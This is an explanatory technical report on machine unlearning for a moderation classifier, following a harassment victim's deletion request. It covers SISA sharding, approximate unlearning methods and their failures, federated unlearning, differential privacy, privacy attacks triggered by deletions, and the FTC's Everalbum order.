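| Test set | Two replies, and the results measured on them | Delete the replies and test again |
| Backups | Old copies of all of the above | Delete them, or repeat the deletion whenever staff restore one |

Removing three messages from a validation set of several thousand will rarely move the threshold, and recalculating it takes little compute. The smaller model is easier to overlook because it may never have trained on Dana's messages, but it learned from scores that they influenced. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, use a strict definition that covers this case, under which a clean model may not be trained on the deleted data or on anything computed from an affected model.

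The service also has to find the 17 messages, which is difficult if it has removed names and account numbers from them. This problem is probably common. Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) say in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* that companies typically redact user content before training on it.

One solution is to store with each example a code computed from the author's account number and a secret key. When a user asks for erasure, the service must recompute their code and look up the matching examples before it deletes their account number. Someone who stole the dataset without the key couldn't link the examples to the user's account, but could see which ones had the same author. Searching by code won't find messages that other people wrote about the user.

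### Exact unlearning

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and everything else the retain set. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. U is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

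The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that two runs on the same messages can produce different parameters. Runs on different messages can also produce the same parameters, so Dana can't confirm the deletion by inspecting the new model. Confirming it requires evidence of how the service trained the model, such as an auditor's check of its code.

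Retraining from scratch on the retain set, the training data left after the deletion, is exact by definition. Approximate methods, which edit the finished model, are faster but do not guarantee exact deletion.

### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to retrain only part of a system. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With 20 shards of 10 slices, it works like this:

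1. The service splits the 125,000 messages at random into 20 shards of 6,250.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within each shard, it trains on one slice of 625 messages and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that point. It then trains on slices 1 and 2 together, saves again, and continues until the model has trained on all ten.
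4. To judge a new message, all 20 models classify it and the majority decides.

If a deleted message was in slice 7 of shard 12, the service reloads that shard's checkpoint from after slice 6 and repeats the last four training steps without the message. The other 19 models don't need retraining because they were never trained on it. The service must also discard the shard's old checkpoints from slice 7 onwards, because they were trained on the message.

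Step 7 trains on seven slices, step 8 on eight, and so on. If each step makes the same number of passes through its data, training a whole shard costs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, and repeating steps 7 to 10 costs 34, or 62%. A message in slice 1 costs the full 55 units and one in slice 10 costs only 10. For R slices, the average is

(2R + 1) / (3R)

of the cost of a shard. With ten slices this is 70%, and since a shard is a twentieth of the data, one deletion costs 3.5% of full retraining. Adding more slices barely helps, because the average never falls below two thirds. Most of the saving comes from the shards.

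The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. The table assumes that each request concerns one randomly placed message.

| Requests | Shards affected, if handled together | Cost together, relative to full retraining | Cost one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 29% | 35% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 79% | 175% |

Dana's request concerns twelve training messages. If they were scattered at random, they would affect about nine shards, and removing them would take 34% of the work of full retraining. Removing them from a single slice would take 3.5%, so it makes sense to keep each person's messages in one slice instead of placing each message separately. S K and colleagues report that with ten shards and random placement, a request covering many examples typically affects eight or nine shards. Their method groups examples that the service is likely to delete together,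 which reduces the number of affected shards to between two and five.

A service could also put data from the people most likely to request deletion in a few small shards. When Bourtoule and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The approach would be riskier in moderation because abusive tweets disappear faster than harmless ones. Grouping the data most likely to be deleted could put much of the abuse in a few shards and leave models trained on the other shards with too few abusive examples.

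### What 500 harmful examples can teach

Even with random placement, each model has only about 500 harmful messages to learn from, across every kind of abuse. If 40 of the 125,000 messages are grooming, each model gets two on average.

Voting makes rare abuse even harder to catch. Suppose six messages in the training set use "the lighthouse", the harassers' code for Dana's flat. At most six of the 20 models have an example of it, and a majority needs 11. A single model trained on all six messages might have learned the code. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting votes preserves more of what those six models learned. If they give a message 0.9 and the others give it 0.1, the average is 0.34, and a low threshold could still catch the message.

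Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. They checked that training time was proportional to the amount of data, then calculated the speed-up from how much data had to be used for retraining.

| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 points |
| Photos of house numbers | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 points |
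| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's top five. Accuracy fell most when each shard had few examples per category, as would be the case for rare kinds of abuse in a moderation classifier. Starting from a model already trained on public data helped. On a task with 100 categories and ten shards, the accuracy of the model's top answer fell by about 4 points. The speed-up from sharding disappeared above roughly three deletion requests per shard, which would be 60 requests in total for Dana's service.

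In the closest test on text, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used SISA with five shards to train BERT on three language tasks. Accuracy fell from 93% to 92%, from 82% to 80% and from 75% to 70%. They claim that retraining was 100 times faster, but their timings show a factor of 11 to 13. Each shard had about 9,600 examples, and SISA did worse when the researchers reduced the data. They measured only accuracy, which can stay high while a classifier misses most of a rare class.

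SISA also takes more storage and computation to run. Twenty shards of ten slices each need up to 200 checkpoints, or about 88 GB for a model the size of BERT. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues avoid most of this storage by training only small added layers, which have 1% to 5% as many parameters as the model. The larger burden is running 20 models on every new message. The service could train one small model to reproduce their combined output, but would have to retrain that model after every deletion.

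### Deletions that reveal who left

Retraining can create a privacy risk. If Ben saved the score for his message before Ana asked for deletion and checks it again afterwards, a drop from 0.97 to 0.55 suggests that the message was in her data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) studied attacks that compare a model before and after a deletion, and found that SISA's averaging weakened them. If only one of 20 models changes its score from 0.97 to 0.55, the average falls by 0.02.

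SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the published model. They might depend on it, for example, if researchers show that certain users are easy to identify from the model and those users all ask for their data to be deleted. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves the guarantee only under this assumption, and gives a modified version of SISA, with independently drawn shards, for requests that do depend on the model.

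### Deletion by subtraction

Removing a message's influence from a classifier built from simple totals doesn't require retraining. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, train a base model on a small part of the data and freeze it. They sort all the messages into groups of similar ones, store the totals of the base model's errors for each group, and use these totals to correct its predictions. To delete a message, the system subtracts that message's contribution from the totals.

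On 1.4 million online comments, a deletion took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 109 seconds for SISA with five shards. Accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.7% for SISA. However, the base model alone scored 92.3% after training on 0.5% of the comments, so the deletable data raised accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The 0.2-second figure is also for deleting only a comment's label, so the text still influences how the system forms its groups. Tavory and colleagues offer a stricter version that removes the text as well, but this reduces accuracy further. In both versions, about one deletion in 200 affects data used for the base model and requires a full rebuild.

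### When a client leaves federated training

Federated learning makes deletion harder because each round starts from the previous round's result. In the earlier example, Ana, Dana and Leo raised the parameter for "rat" from 0.40 to 0.46. If each phone's training always ends at the same value as before (1.00 for Ana, 0.60 for Dana and 0.30 for Leo), a second round leaves the parameter at 0.46.

If Ana now leaves, the server could subtract her two contributions, which total 0.11, and get 0.35. But two rounds without her would have produced 0.40. In the second round, Dana's and Leo's phones started from a value that Ana had raised, so their updates compensated for hers, and subtracting hers leaves that compensation in place.

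Retraining with the remaining clients would be exact, but some of their phones may be offline or have deleted the messages they trained on. Researchers have proposed several cheaper remedies:

- **Rollback.** The server returns to a saved model from before the client had much influence and continues training from there. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method of this kind called SIFU. It works best for clients who joined late.
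- **Corrected updates.** The server stores clients' past updates. After someone leaves, the remaining clients train briefly from a clean model, and the server combines the direction of each new update with the size of the old one. This is FedEraser, from *Federated Unlearning* by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020).
- **Replay.** The server estimates the remaining clients' updates from stored gradients and models, which spares the phones most of the work. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes this approach, called FedRecover.
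- **Clusters.** The service divides clients into groups and retrains only the group that the person left. According to Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, one such method, KNOT, was up to 85% faster, and another, FedCIO, is exact because its groups never mix.

FedEraser was 3.4 to 4.8 times faster than retraining in tests with 20 clients, and the models it produced were on average 0.61% less accurate. Membership inference worked about as badly on them as on retrained models. But FedEraser is approximate, because the sizes of the old updates still reflect the departed client. When Liu and colleagues stored updates less often, the model became more accurate on that client's data, which they attribute to leftover influence. None of their four datasets contained text.

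FedEraser's storage grows with the number of saved rounds, the clients in each round and the size of the model, according to *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026). The phones trained only 769 of the grooming detector's parameters, so saving every update from 1,000 phones in each of 100 rounds would take about 0.3 GB. If the phones had trained all of BERT, saving the updates would take about 44 TB.

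The loss of privacy may be harder to accept. FedEraser stores individual updates on the server, each linked to a client, which would make gradient inversion easier. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so a service can't combine it with FedEraser in its standard form. Training in clusters doesn't require storing these updates, but it weakens other protections. If a round has 50 phones from one cluster instead of 1,000 from the whole network, the same privacy noise distorts the average 20 times as much.

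### Can differential privacy replace deletion?

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a model, so removing that data should have little effect. A service that trains its classifier this way might therefore delete Dana's messages without retraining. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) analyses unlearning algorithms of this kind, which "do not do anything" when a deletion request arrives.

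However, a guarantee of ε = 1 per person covers only one departure. After ten people leave, the right comparison is with a model trained without any of them. For k people, the guarantee becomes

ε_k = k · ε

δ_k = k · e^((k − 1)ε) · δ

For ten people, ε is 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of about 22,000, and δ is about 81,000 times larger than for one person. A δ of one in a million would become 8%. These are worst-case limits and the real effect may be much smaller, but the service could no longer claim that its classifier was close to one trained without those ten people's data.

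Dana's protection doesn't weaken when nine strangers also request deletion. The differential privacy guarantee for one person holds whatever the rest of the data contains, so an attacker still learns little about whether her messages were in the training set. If deletion is meant to protect each person from such attacks, a small ε may be enough. This argument is weaker if the ten people belonged to the same group chat, because their messages may all reveal the same secret.

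Bourtoule and colleagues reject the idea altogether. They hold that a deleted message must have no influence on the model, which would require ε = 0, and a model trained with ε = 0 can't learn anything from its data. The gap is often wider in practice than in this example, because many guarantees have an ε well above 1 or cover only single messages.

### Deleting on a schedule

Moderation teams already have to retrain their classifiers because scammers change their scripts and harassers invent new coded terms. A team that retrains every month can delete a user's stored messages immediately and leave them out of the next run. This takes almost no extra work, whether one person has asked for deletion or a thousand have.

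For a classifier of this size, scheduled retraining looks better than SISA. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' baseline took 26 to 31 minutes to retrain on 48,000 examples, so 125,000 messages would take roughly 70 to 80 minutes on the same hardware. SISA would save about an hour per request, but it would weaken detection and require running 20 models. After 29 separate one-message requests, it would have used as much computation as one full retraining. SISA makes more sense if training takes days, requests are rare and each one is urgent.

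Retraining on a schedule delays deletion. With monthly retraining, Dana's messages would influence the classifier for another two weeks on average, plus the time needed to test and release the new version. Differential privacy is more useful during this wait than as a permanent substitute for retraining, because it limits what the old classifier can reveal, and each retraining resets the number of people awaiting deletion to zero. With ε = 0.1 per person, the guarantee for ten people waiting together would be ε = 1.

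Scheduled retraining removes the influence of Dana's messages only if the team starts from a model that was never trained on them. Many teams save time by continuing to train last month's classifier on new data, which would preserve that influence. The team also has to replace the smaller model on users' phones, and a phone that stays offline will keep the old one.

Batching requests also gives the team time to check what training data it is about to lose. Ng and colleagues warn that malicious clients may request deletion to weaken a model. If the people harassing Dana all asked the service to erase their messages, the next classifier might be trained without any examples of "the lighthouse". A team that tested the new version before release could notice the gap and write replacement examples.

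## Tests of unlearning without full retraining

Dana's service could avoid both full retraining and SISA's 20 separate models by editing its existing classifier. The aim is to make the edited classifier behave much like one retrained without her messages, but regulators may not accept this approximation as deletion.

### Measuring closeness to a retrained model

With A, U, D and F as in the definition of exact unlearning, U is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

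Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The formula looks like differential privacy, but it compares an edited model with a retrained one, so a small ε here doesn't show that the retrained model protects anyone's privacy.

According to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), most approximate unlearning algorithms rely on rules of thumb, without proof that the models they produce are close to retrained ones.

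### Three ways to edit a classifier

Training reduces a model's error ℓ by moving its parameters θ in the direction opposite to the gradient ∇ℓ. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set F, with a step size η:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ℓ(θ; F)

Ascent can damage the rest of the model, so many methods also train on the retain set R. Averaging the error over each set separately gives

θ ← θ − η · [∇ℓ(θ; R) − ∇ℓ(θ; F)]

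Influence-based correction instead estimates where training would have ended without the forget set:

θ ← θ + H⁻¹ · (sum of ∇ℓ over the examples in F)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total error on the retain set changes as the parameters change.

The earlier toy model, which scored the word "meds" at 0.75 with Ben's threat and 0.67 after retraining without it, shows how these differ. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, the three methods do this:

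| Method | What happens to the score |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Reaches 0.67 after three steps, then keeps falling and drops below zero after 15 |
| Ascent with training on the retain set | Falls by 0.033 at every step and never settles |
| Influence-based correction | Reaches 0.67 in one step |

Gradient ascent reaches the right answer but then moves past it, so the service would have to know that answer already to stop there. Halving the weight of the ascent term in the second method makes the score settle, but at the wrong value, 0.33.

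Influence-based correction is exact here only because squared error is quadratic. For a real classifier, it gives an estimate. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for BERT, which has 110 million parameters, it would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Practical methods therefore have to approximate H.

The same correction can change a detail in a message without removing the whole message. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) proposes this for names and phone numbers that recur across many emails. A service could mask Maya's name in five messages, then correct the model for the difference between the old and new versions.

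### Why gradient ascent fails

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested the two ascent methods on a small image classifier. For each forget set and choice of settings, it compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, because training is random and a single pair could match by luck.

Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the forget set contained the most influential images, no setting showed any sign of unlearning. Some settings removed ten random images without much damage, but the researchers could identify those settings only by checking against retrained models. On one other forget set, ascent with retain-set training sometimes worked, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

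The underlying problem is that forgotten and retained examples resemble each other. If a service deletes a random set of messages, a retrained classifier should do about as well on them as on any other messages it has never processed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the chance of the two accuracies differing by at least t is at most

2 · e^(−2 · |F| · t²)

where |F| is the number of deleted messages. For 1,000 messages, there is at most a 1.3% chance of a gap of five percentage points or more. If the retrained classifier is 92% accurate on new messages, it should also be about 92% accurate on the deleted ones. Ascent tries to make the classifier get them wrong, which moves it away from the retrained model.

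In a simplified classifier that the researchers analyse, ascent can even push a word's weight in the wrong direction. Suppose a word appears only in abusive messages. Its weight w then satisfies

w · e^w = s / λ

where s is the share of messages containing the word and λ is a penalty on large weights. Say that 500 of 10,000 messages contain "rat", and the service deletes 100 messages, four of which contain it. The share rises slightly, from 5% to 5.01%, so with λ = 0.01 retraining raises the weight from 1.327 to 1.328. Ascent with retain-set training effectively uses the retained share minus the forgotten share, 5.01% − 4%, and the weight falls to 0.57. Leaving the classifier alone would have been far more accurate.

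### When many people post the same abuse

Suppose 40 accounts send Dana the same message, "the whole Tuesday quiz laughs at you", and reviewers label every copy as harassment. Twenty of the senders later ask for their data to be erased. A classifier retrained without their copies would have the other 20 to learn from, so it should still recognise the message.

If every message has equal weight, ascent on the 20 deleted copies exactly cancels training on the 20 that remain, so the classifier learns nothing from any of the 40. Averaging over deleted and retained messages separately makes this worse, because with 125,000 messages in total, each deleted copy would count about 6,000 times as much as a retained message.

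Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example of this cancellation. The retrained model classified 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly, while the solution favoured by ascent got 10 right. Further training on the remaining points may not fix this, because the model can get stuck at the worse solution.

Duplicates also make a successful deletion harder to interpret. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that near-copies can preserve a model's behaviour even after exact retraining. One of the 20 senders might therefore find that the score for the insult has hardly changed, even though the service deleted every trace of that sender's copy.

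Ascent can also raise the error on retained messages that are similar, but not identical, to the deleted one. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove for a simple linear model that the extra error on a retained example grows with the square of its similarity to the deleted one, so it is nine times as large at a similarity of 0.9 as at 0.3. Dana's own replies were probably labelled harmless, so ascent would push the classifier towards flagging them, along with similar replies from other victims of harassment. The classifier's average accuracy might still barely change.

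Dolgova and Stich reduce this damage by training a small "teacher" model on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. The main model then learns to copy the teacher's predictions for the deleted examples. In image tests, this method brought the main model much closer to a retrained model than random labels did.

### A test on a toxicity classifier

Experiments on abuse classifiers are rare. The most relevant is by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, who used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify sentences as toxic or normal. They deliberately trained it with every sentence about LGBTQ people labelled normal, then used unlearning to undo the effect of the wrong labels on toxic ones. These are results on new sentences:

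| Method | Toxic LGBTQ sentences still called normal | Harmless LGBTQ sentences classified correctly | Other sentences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| More training on the retain set | 48% | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 44% | 67% | 76% |
| SalUn (edits the most relevant parameters) | 12% | 58% | 81% |
| GDR (adjusts conflicting gradients) | 20% | 84% | 86% |
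| Cheng and colleagues' method | 14% | 86% | 85% |

After gradient ascent, the model wrongly flagged 33% of harmless LGBTQ sentences, up from about 5%, and still missed 44% of the toxic ones. Cheng and colleagues' method first raises the model's error on the forget set, then restores its performance on related sentences while limiting how much it relearns the forgotten ones. With this method, the model still wrongly flagged 14% of harmless LGBTQ sentences, about three times the share before unlearning.

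The experiment shows how unlearning can harm a model's judgments of other posts about the same group, but it doesn't test privacy. Cheng and colleagues wanted the model to reverse its judgment of the forgotten sentences, whereas deletion for privacy should make the model predict what it would if retrained without them.

Other text studies also have different goals. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests the removal of planted triggers on a hate speech dataset, and *Delete and Retain* (2025) removes whole categories from document classifiers. Neither deletes one user's messages from a moderation classifier. The mathematical results about similar examples should carry over from images to text where their assumptions hold, but the success rates may not.

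### Same model, different data

Gradient ascent needs only the trained model and the deleted messages, so it would suit a service that discards its training data once the classifier is ready. But Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no method limited to these two inputs can always succeed.

Suppose a simple scam filter flags accounts by how many strangers they message in a day. It sets its threshold halfway between the busiest harmless account and the least busy scam account. Two possible training sets give the same filter:

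| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest harmless account | 10 | 10 |
| Scam accounts | 20, 22, 90 | 20, 80, 90 |
| Threshold | 15 | 15 |
| Threshold after deleting the account at 20 | 16 | 45 |

A forget-only method receives the same information in both cases, a threshold of 15 and a deleted scam account at 20. That information doesn't determine whether the new threshold should be 16 or 45, so any single answer is off by at least 14.5 in one case.

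Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the method must leave a model nearly unchanged at least 99% of the time when there is nothing to delete. After the deletion, it should land far from the correct threshold at most 1% of the time. But 16 and 45 are far apart, so in at least one of the two cases it will miss at least half the time. That is at least 50 times the 1% limit, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Radić and colleagues show that for support vector machines, a common type of classifier, no fixed ε can cover every dataset and deletion.

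A model could avoid this by storing more about its training data. For the threshold filter, preparing for up to m deletions can require storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training stores. This would work against the original purpose, because information stored in a model can leak.

Keeping the retained messages avoids the impossibility result. RELOAD, a method by Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, needs the retained data but not the deleted data. The service saves the gradient of the total error at the end of training. When Dana asks for erasure, it can delete her messages immediately and recover their combined gradient by subtraction:

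∇ℓ(F) = ∇ℓ(D) − ∇ℓ(R)

RELOAD takes one ascent step, resets the parameters most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains on the retain set. It often came closer to a retrained model than methods that used the deleted data. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, it removed information about particular people in under eight minutes, using less than 0.025% of the retain set. This is one of the strongest recent results, but RELOAD doesn't formally guarantee that the resulting model will be close to a retrained one.

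The saved gradient may be a privacy risk. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing examples from it would be difficult, partly because images recovered from gradients are usually unrecognisable. But DAGER, the attack described earlier, recovered text almost perfectly from gradients. If Dana deleted only one message, the subtraction would isolate that message's gradient. The service should therefore replace the saved gradient after each deletion.

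### Exposing the people who stay

Even perfect retraining can reveal other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose a service publishes the median age of five children who reported grooming. The ages are 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16, so the median is 13. The 16-year-old is a fake account run by an attacker, who then asks the service to delete it. If the service uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 12, and the attacker learns that another child is 12.

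An exact median reveals one person's value even without deletions, so the researchers also built a task that a service can perform privately once but not after repeated deletions. The service publishes the number of phrases whose count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker submits 300 messages containing "the lighthouse" and then deletes two. If nobody else used the phrase, 298 remain, and the phrase is left out of the total because the remainder is 1. If one other person used it once, 299 remain, the remainder is 2, and the published total is one higher.

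By testing many phrases in different combinations, the attacker can reconstruct most of the remaining data even if the counts are slightly noisy. In the strongest version, the attacker controls only a tiny share of the records. No moderation classifier performs this odd task, and Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that all existing unlearning algorithms are unsafe. They propose requiring that deletions reveal nothing about the people whose records remain beyond what the original model and the deleted records disclose. Publishing an exact total meets this requirement, because the change in the total after Dana's record is deleted reveals only her contribution.

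Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary classifiers in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. On one image dataset, an existing attack identified 80% of the retained examples as training data before unlearning and over 90% after full retraining. The comparison doesn't include how often the attack mistook examples from outside the training set for training data, so the increase may overstate the added risk.

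### Comparing models before and after

Fu and colleagues also built an attack that uses the model from before and after unlearning. It sorts records into deleted, retained and never trained on, using the probability each version assigns to the correct label. For example, that probability might fall from 0.97 to 0.55 for a deleted message, while staying near 0.97 for a retained one and near 0.55 for one the model never trained on.

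One test of the attack used a small language model that rated the sentiment of film reviews, after 2% of the training sentences had been removed. The attack sorted 74% of records correctly after full retraining and 69% after gradient ascent combined with retain-set training, compared with 33% for guessing. The model was easy to attack because it had memorised its data, with 99% accuracy on training sentences and only 46% on new ones. On an image classifier with little memorisation, the attack sorted 38% of records correctly.

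Three defences reduced the attack's success on the film reviews:

| Defence | Records sorted correctly | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 46% |
| Showing only the label | 66% | 46% |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model in training) | 50% | 42% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34% | 31% |

An attacker may not have both versions of the model to compare. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that a service usually replaces the old model at once. But an attacker may have saved the old model's scores, and if the classifier runs on phones, anyone can keep the old file. Meta publishes the parameters of its Scam Alert models, which would make this comparison particularly easy.

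When a service had removed an entire category from an image classifier, Zheng and colleagues could often identify the category from the new model alone. In federated learning, the server normally has both the old and new models. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how a server can use the change in parameters to infer the labels of the deleted data. If a participant withdrew from training a grooming detector, the server might learn that their phone held grooming examples.

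### Who asks for deletion, and when

Researchers often test unlearning by deleting random examples, but people don't make deletion requests at random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) distinguish adaptive from non-adaptive requesters, and collective from individual ones. Adaptive requesters respond to earlier model updates, while non-adaptive ones decide before the first update. Collective requesters coordinate using knowledge of the whole dataset, while individual ones know only their own data and what they can learn from the model.

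Dana might choose to keep her data in the training set, then change her mind when other people's deletions make the classifier reveal more about her. If the service accepts deletion requests only before it releases a final model, she can't respond by requesting deletion herself. The people harassing her would be acting collectively if they all asked to erase their "lighthouse" messages.

Cianfarani and Cohen estimated the worst case by designing requesters that try to damage a model as much as possible through their deletion requests. These requesters chose examples by Shapley value, which measures how much each example contributes to the model's accuracy. In image tests, their requests did clearly more damage than random ones. A moderation team that tests only random deletions could therefore underestimate the effect of a coordinated campaign.

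### Why passing one test proves little

Researchers use three main tests of whether unlearning worked, and a flawed method can pass any of them.

The first test is membership inference, which should do no better on deleted messages than on messages the model never trained on. But a weak attack, such as the loss-based test, may fail to detect deleted messages even if the service has not removed their influence from the model. Membership inference can also miss excessive unlearning. If a retrained model would give Ben's message a score of 0.55 and gradient ascent lowers it to 0.02, a simple attack classifies the message as never seen, although the unusual score could reveal the deletion.

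The second test measures how quickly a model relearns the deleted data. *UNO* (2025) trains an unlearned image generator for 50 steps on 20 deleted images, then does the same with a model that was never trained on them. If the unlearned model relearns them faster, it probably kept traces of the images. To run this test on a classifier, the service would have to keep some of Dana's messages, which defeats the purpose of deleting them.

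The most direct test is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, but *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that two models with similar average accuracy may differ greatly in how they treat individual deleted examples. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught language models invented facts and then tried to remove them. Some methods matched a retrained model on the prompts used in training but retained knowledge that other prompts exposed. A fixed pass mark for preserving the other facts was also unreliable. In 41 of 45 cases, it failed a model that had kept them all.

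A moderation team can test an unlearning method before a real deletion request arrives, using messages whose owners haven't asked for deletion, so it doesn't need to keep real deleted messages. It could unlearn ambiguous messages and groups of near-copies, then compare the edited classifier's score for each one with scores from several classifiers retrained without those messages. A good result wouldn't prove that any later deletion worked.

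### Methods with guarantees

Some methods come with proofs, which are strongest for simple classifiers whose error has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. An influence-type correction can get provably close to the retrained model, and random noise hides the remaining difference. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that this can take less noise than differential privacy, because the amount can depend on the data that remain. Such proofs also need checking, because *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) found and corrected a gap in an earlier one.

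Koloskova and colleagues developed a certified method for neural networks. As S K and colleagues summarise it, the method trains the existing model further on the retain set while adding noise, which gradually makes it harder to tell whether training started from the original model or a retrained one. The method does not need shards or special assumptions about the model's error.

*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) presents SALA, which calculates an upper limit on the gap between unlearning and retraining for each example, because averages can be misleading. A service could set a maximum gap for each of Dana's messages and retrain if SALA's limit for any of them exceeded it.

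A proof about an algorithm may not apply to the software that runs it, because the software rounds numbers and can contain errors. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore check the actual model before its release. Their system, ExecCert, either completes the unlearning method's own proof for that model or certifies how close the model is to one retrained on the current data. On four published implementations, ExecCert changed some decisions about whether to release a model and tightened some overly cautious limits.

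ExecCert has an efficient version for models that keep their text representation fixed and train only a small final layer. The grooming detector has a similar structure, with 769 trained parameters, so its H would have only about 590,000 entries. But retraining so few parameters also takes little compute, and leaving BERT unchanged made that detector much less accurate.

Dana's service trains a whole classifier the size of BERT in 70 to 80 minutes. Training 100 reference models to validate an approximate method, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues did, would take about five days on the same hardware. The service could use that time to honour 100 batches of deletion requests exactly, by retraining after each batch.

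## Regulators' orders and rules on models trained on personal data

Where Dana's service operates partly determines whether it has to retrain its classifier. US regulators have ordered companies that deceived users to destroy whole models. European law starts from the individual's right to erasure, so it matters whether a trained model still contains personal data.

### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the company told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. But it had activated the feature for everyone outside the EU and three US states, and gave them no way to turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

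The company agreed to a settlement in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final that May. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* sets three deadlines, counted from the date of the order:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Which users it covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Those who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
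| Face embeddings (numbers computed from an image of a face) | Those who had not expressly consented | 90 days |
| Models and algorithms | Anyone whose biometric information, including face images, helped to develop them | 90 days |

The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The last row is the broadest because it covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with this data, so one user's photo would be enough. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user consented in time, but it had to delete existing models regardless of consent, and regardless of whether anyone could recover a face from them. The order did not allow Everalbum to edit a model to remove some users' influence instead of deleting it. Everalbum could still train new models on users' photos if it first explained the purpose separately from its privacy policy and obtained express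 consent.

Everalbum could keep material only if a law, court or government agency required it to, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days after that requirement ended, it had to swear that it had deleted the material.

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy imposed on Everalbum to the FTC's earlier case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But earlier settlements had let other companies keep models built from improperly obtained data, and FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum decision a "course correction", according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

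The Ever app had already closed in August 2020, but the company continued to operate as Paravision, as Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes. Deleting the models therefore affected a continuing business. Outsiders could not check the deletion themselves, but at a privacy group's request, the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade secrets removed, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

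Suppose Dana's service had promised to delete users' messages when they closed their accounts, but kept training on them. An order with similar wording would cover its classifier, and probably also the smaller model for phones, because the service used the messages indirectly to develop that model. However, the FTC's case against Everalbum was based on deception. A company that tells users their data will stay in models it has already trained, as Anthropic does, has not broken the same promise.

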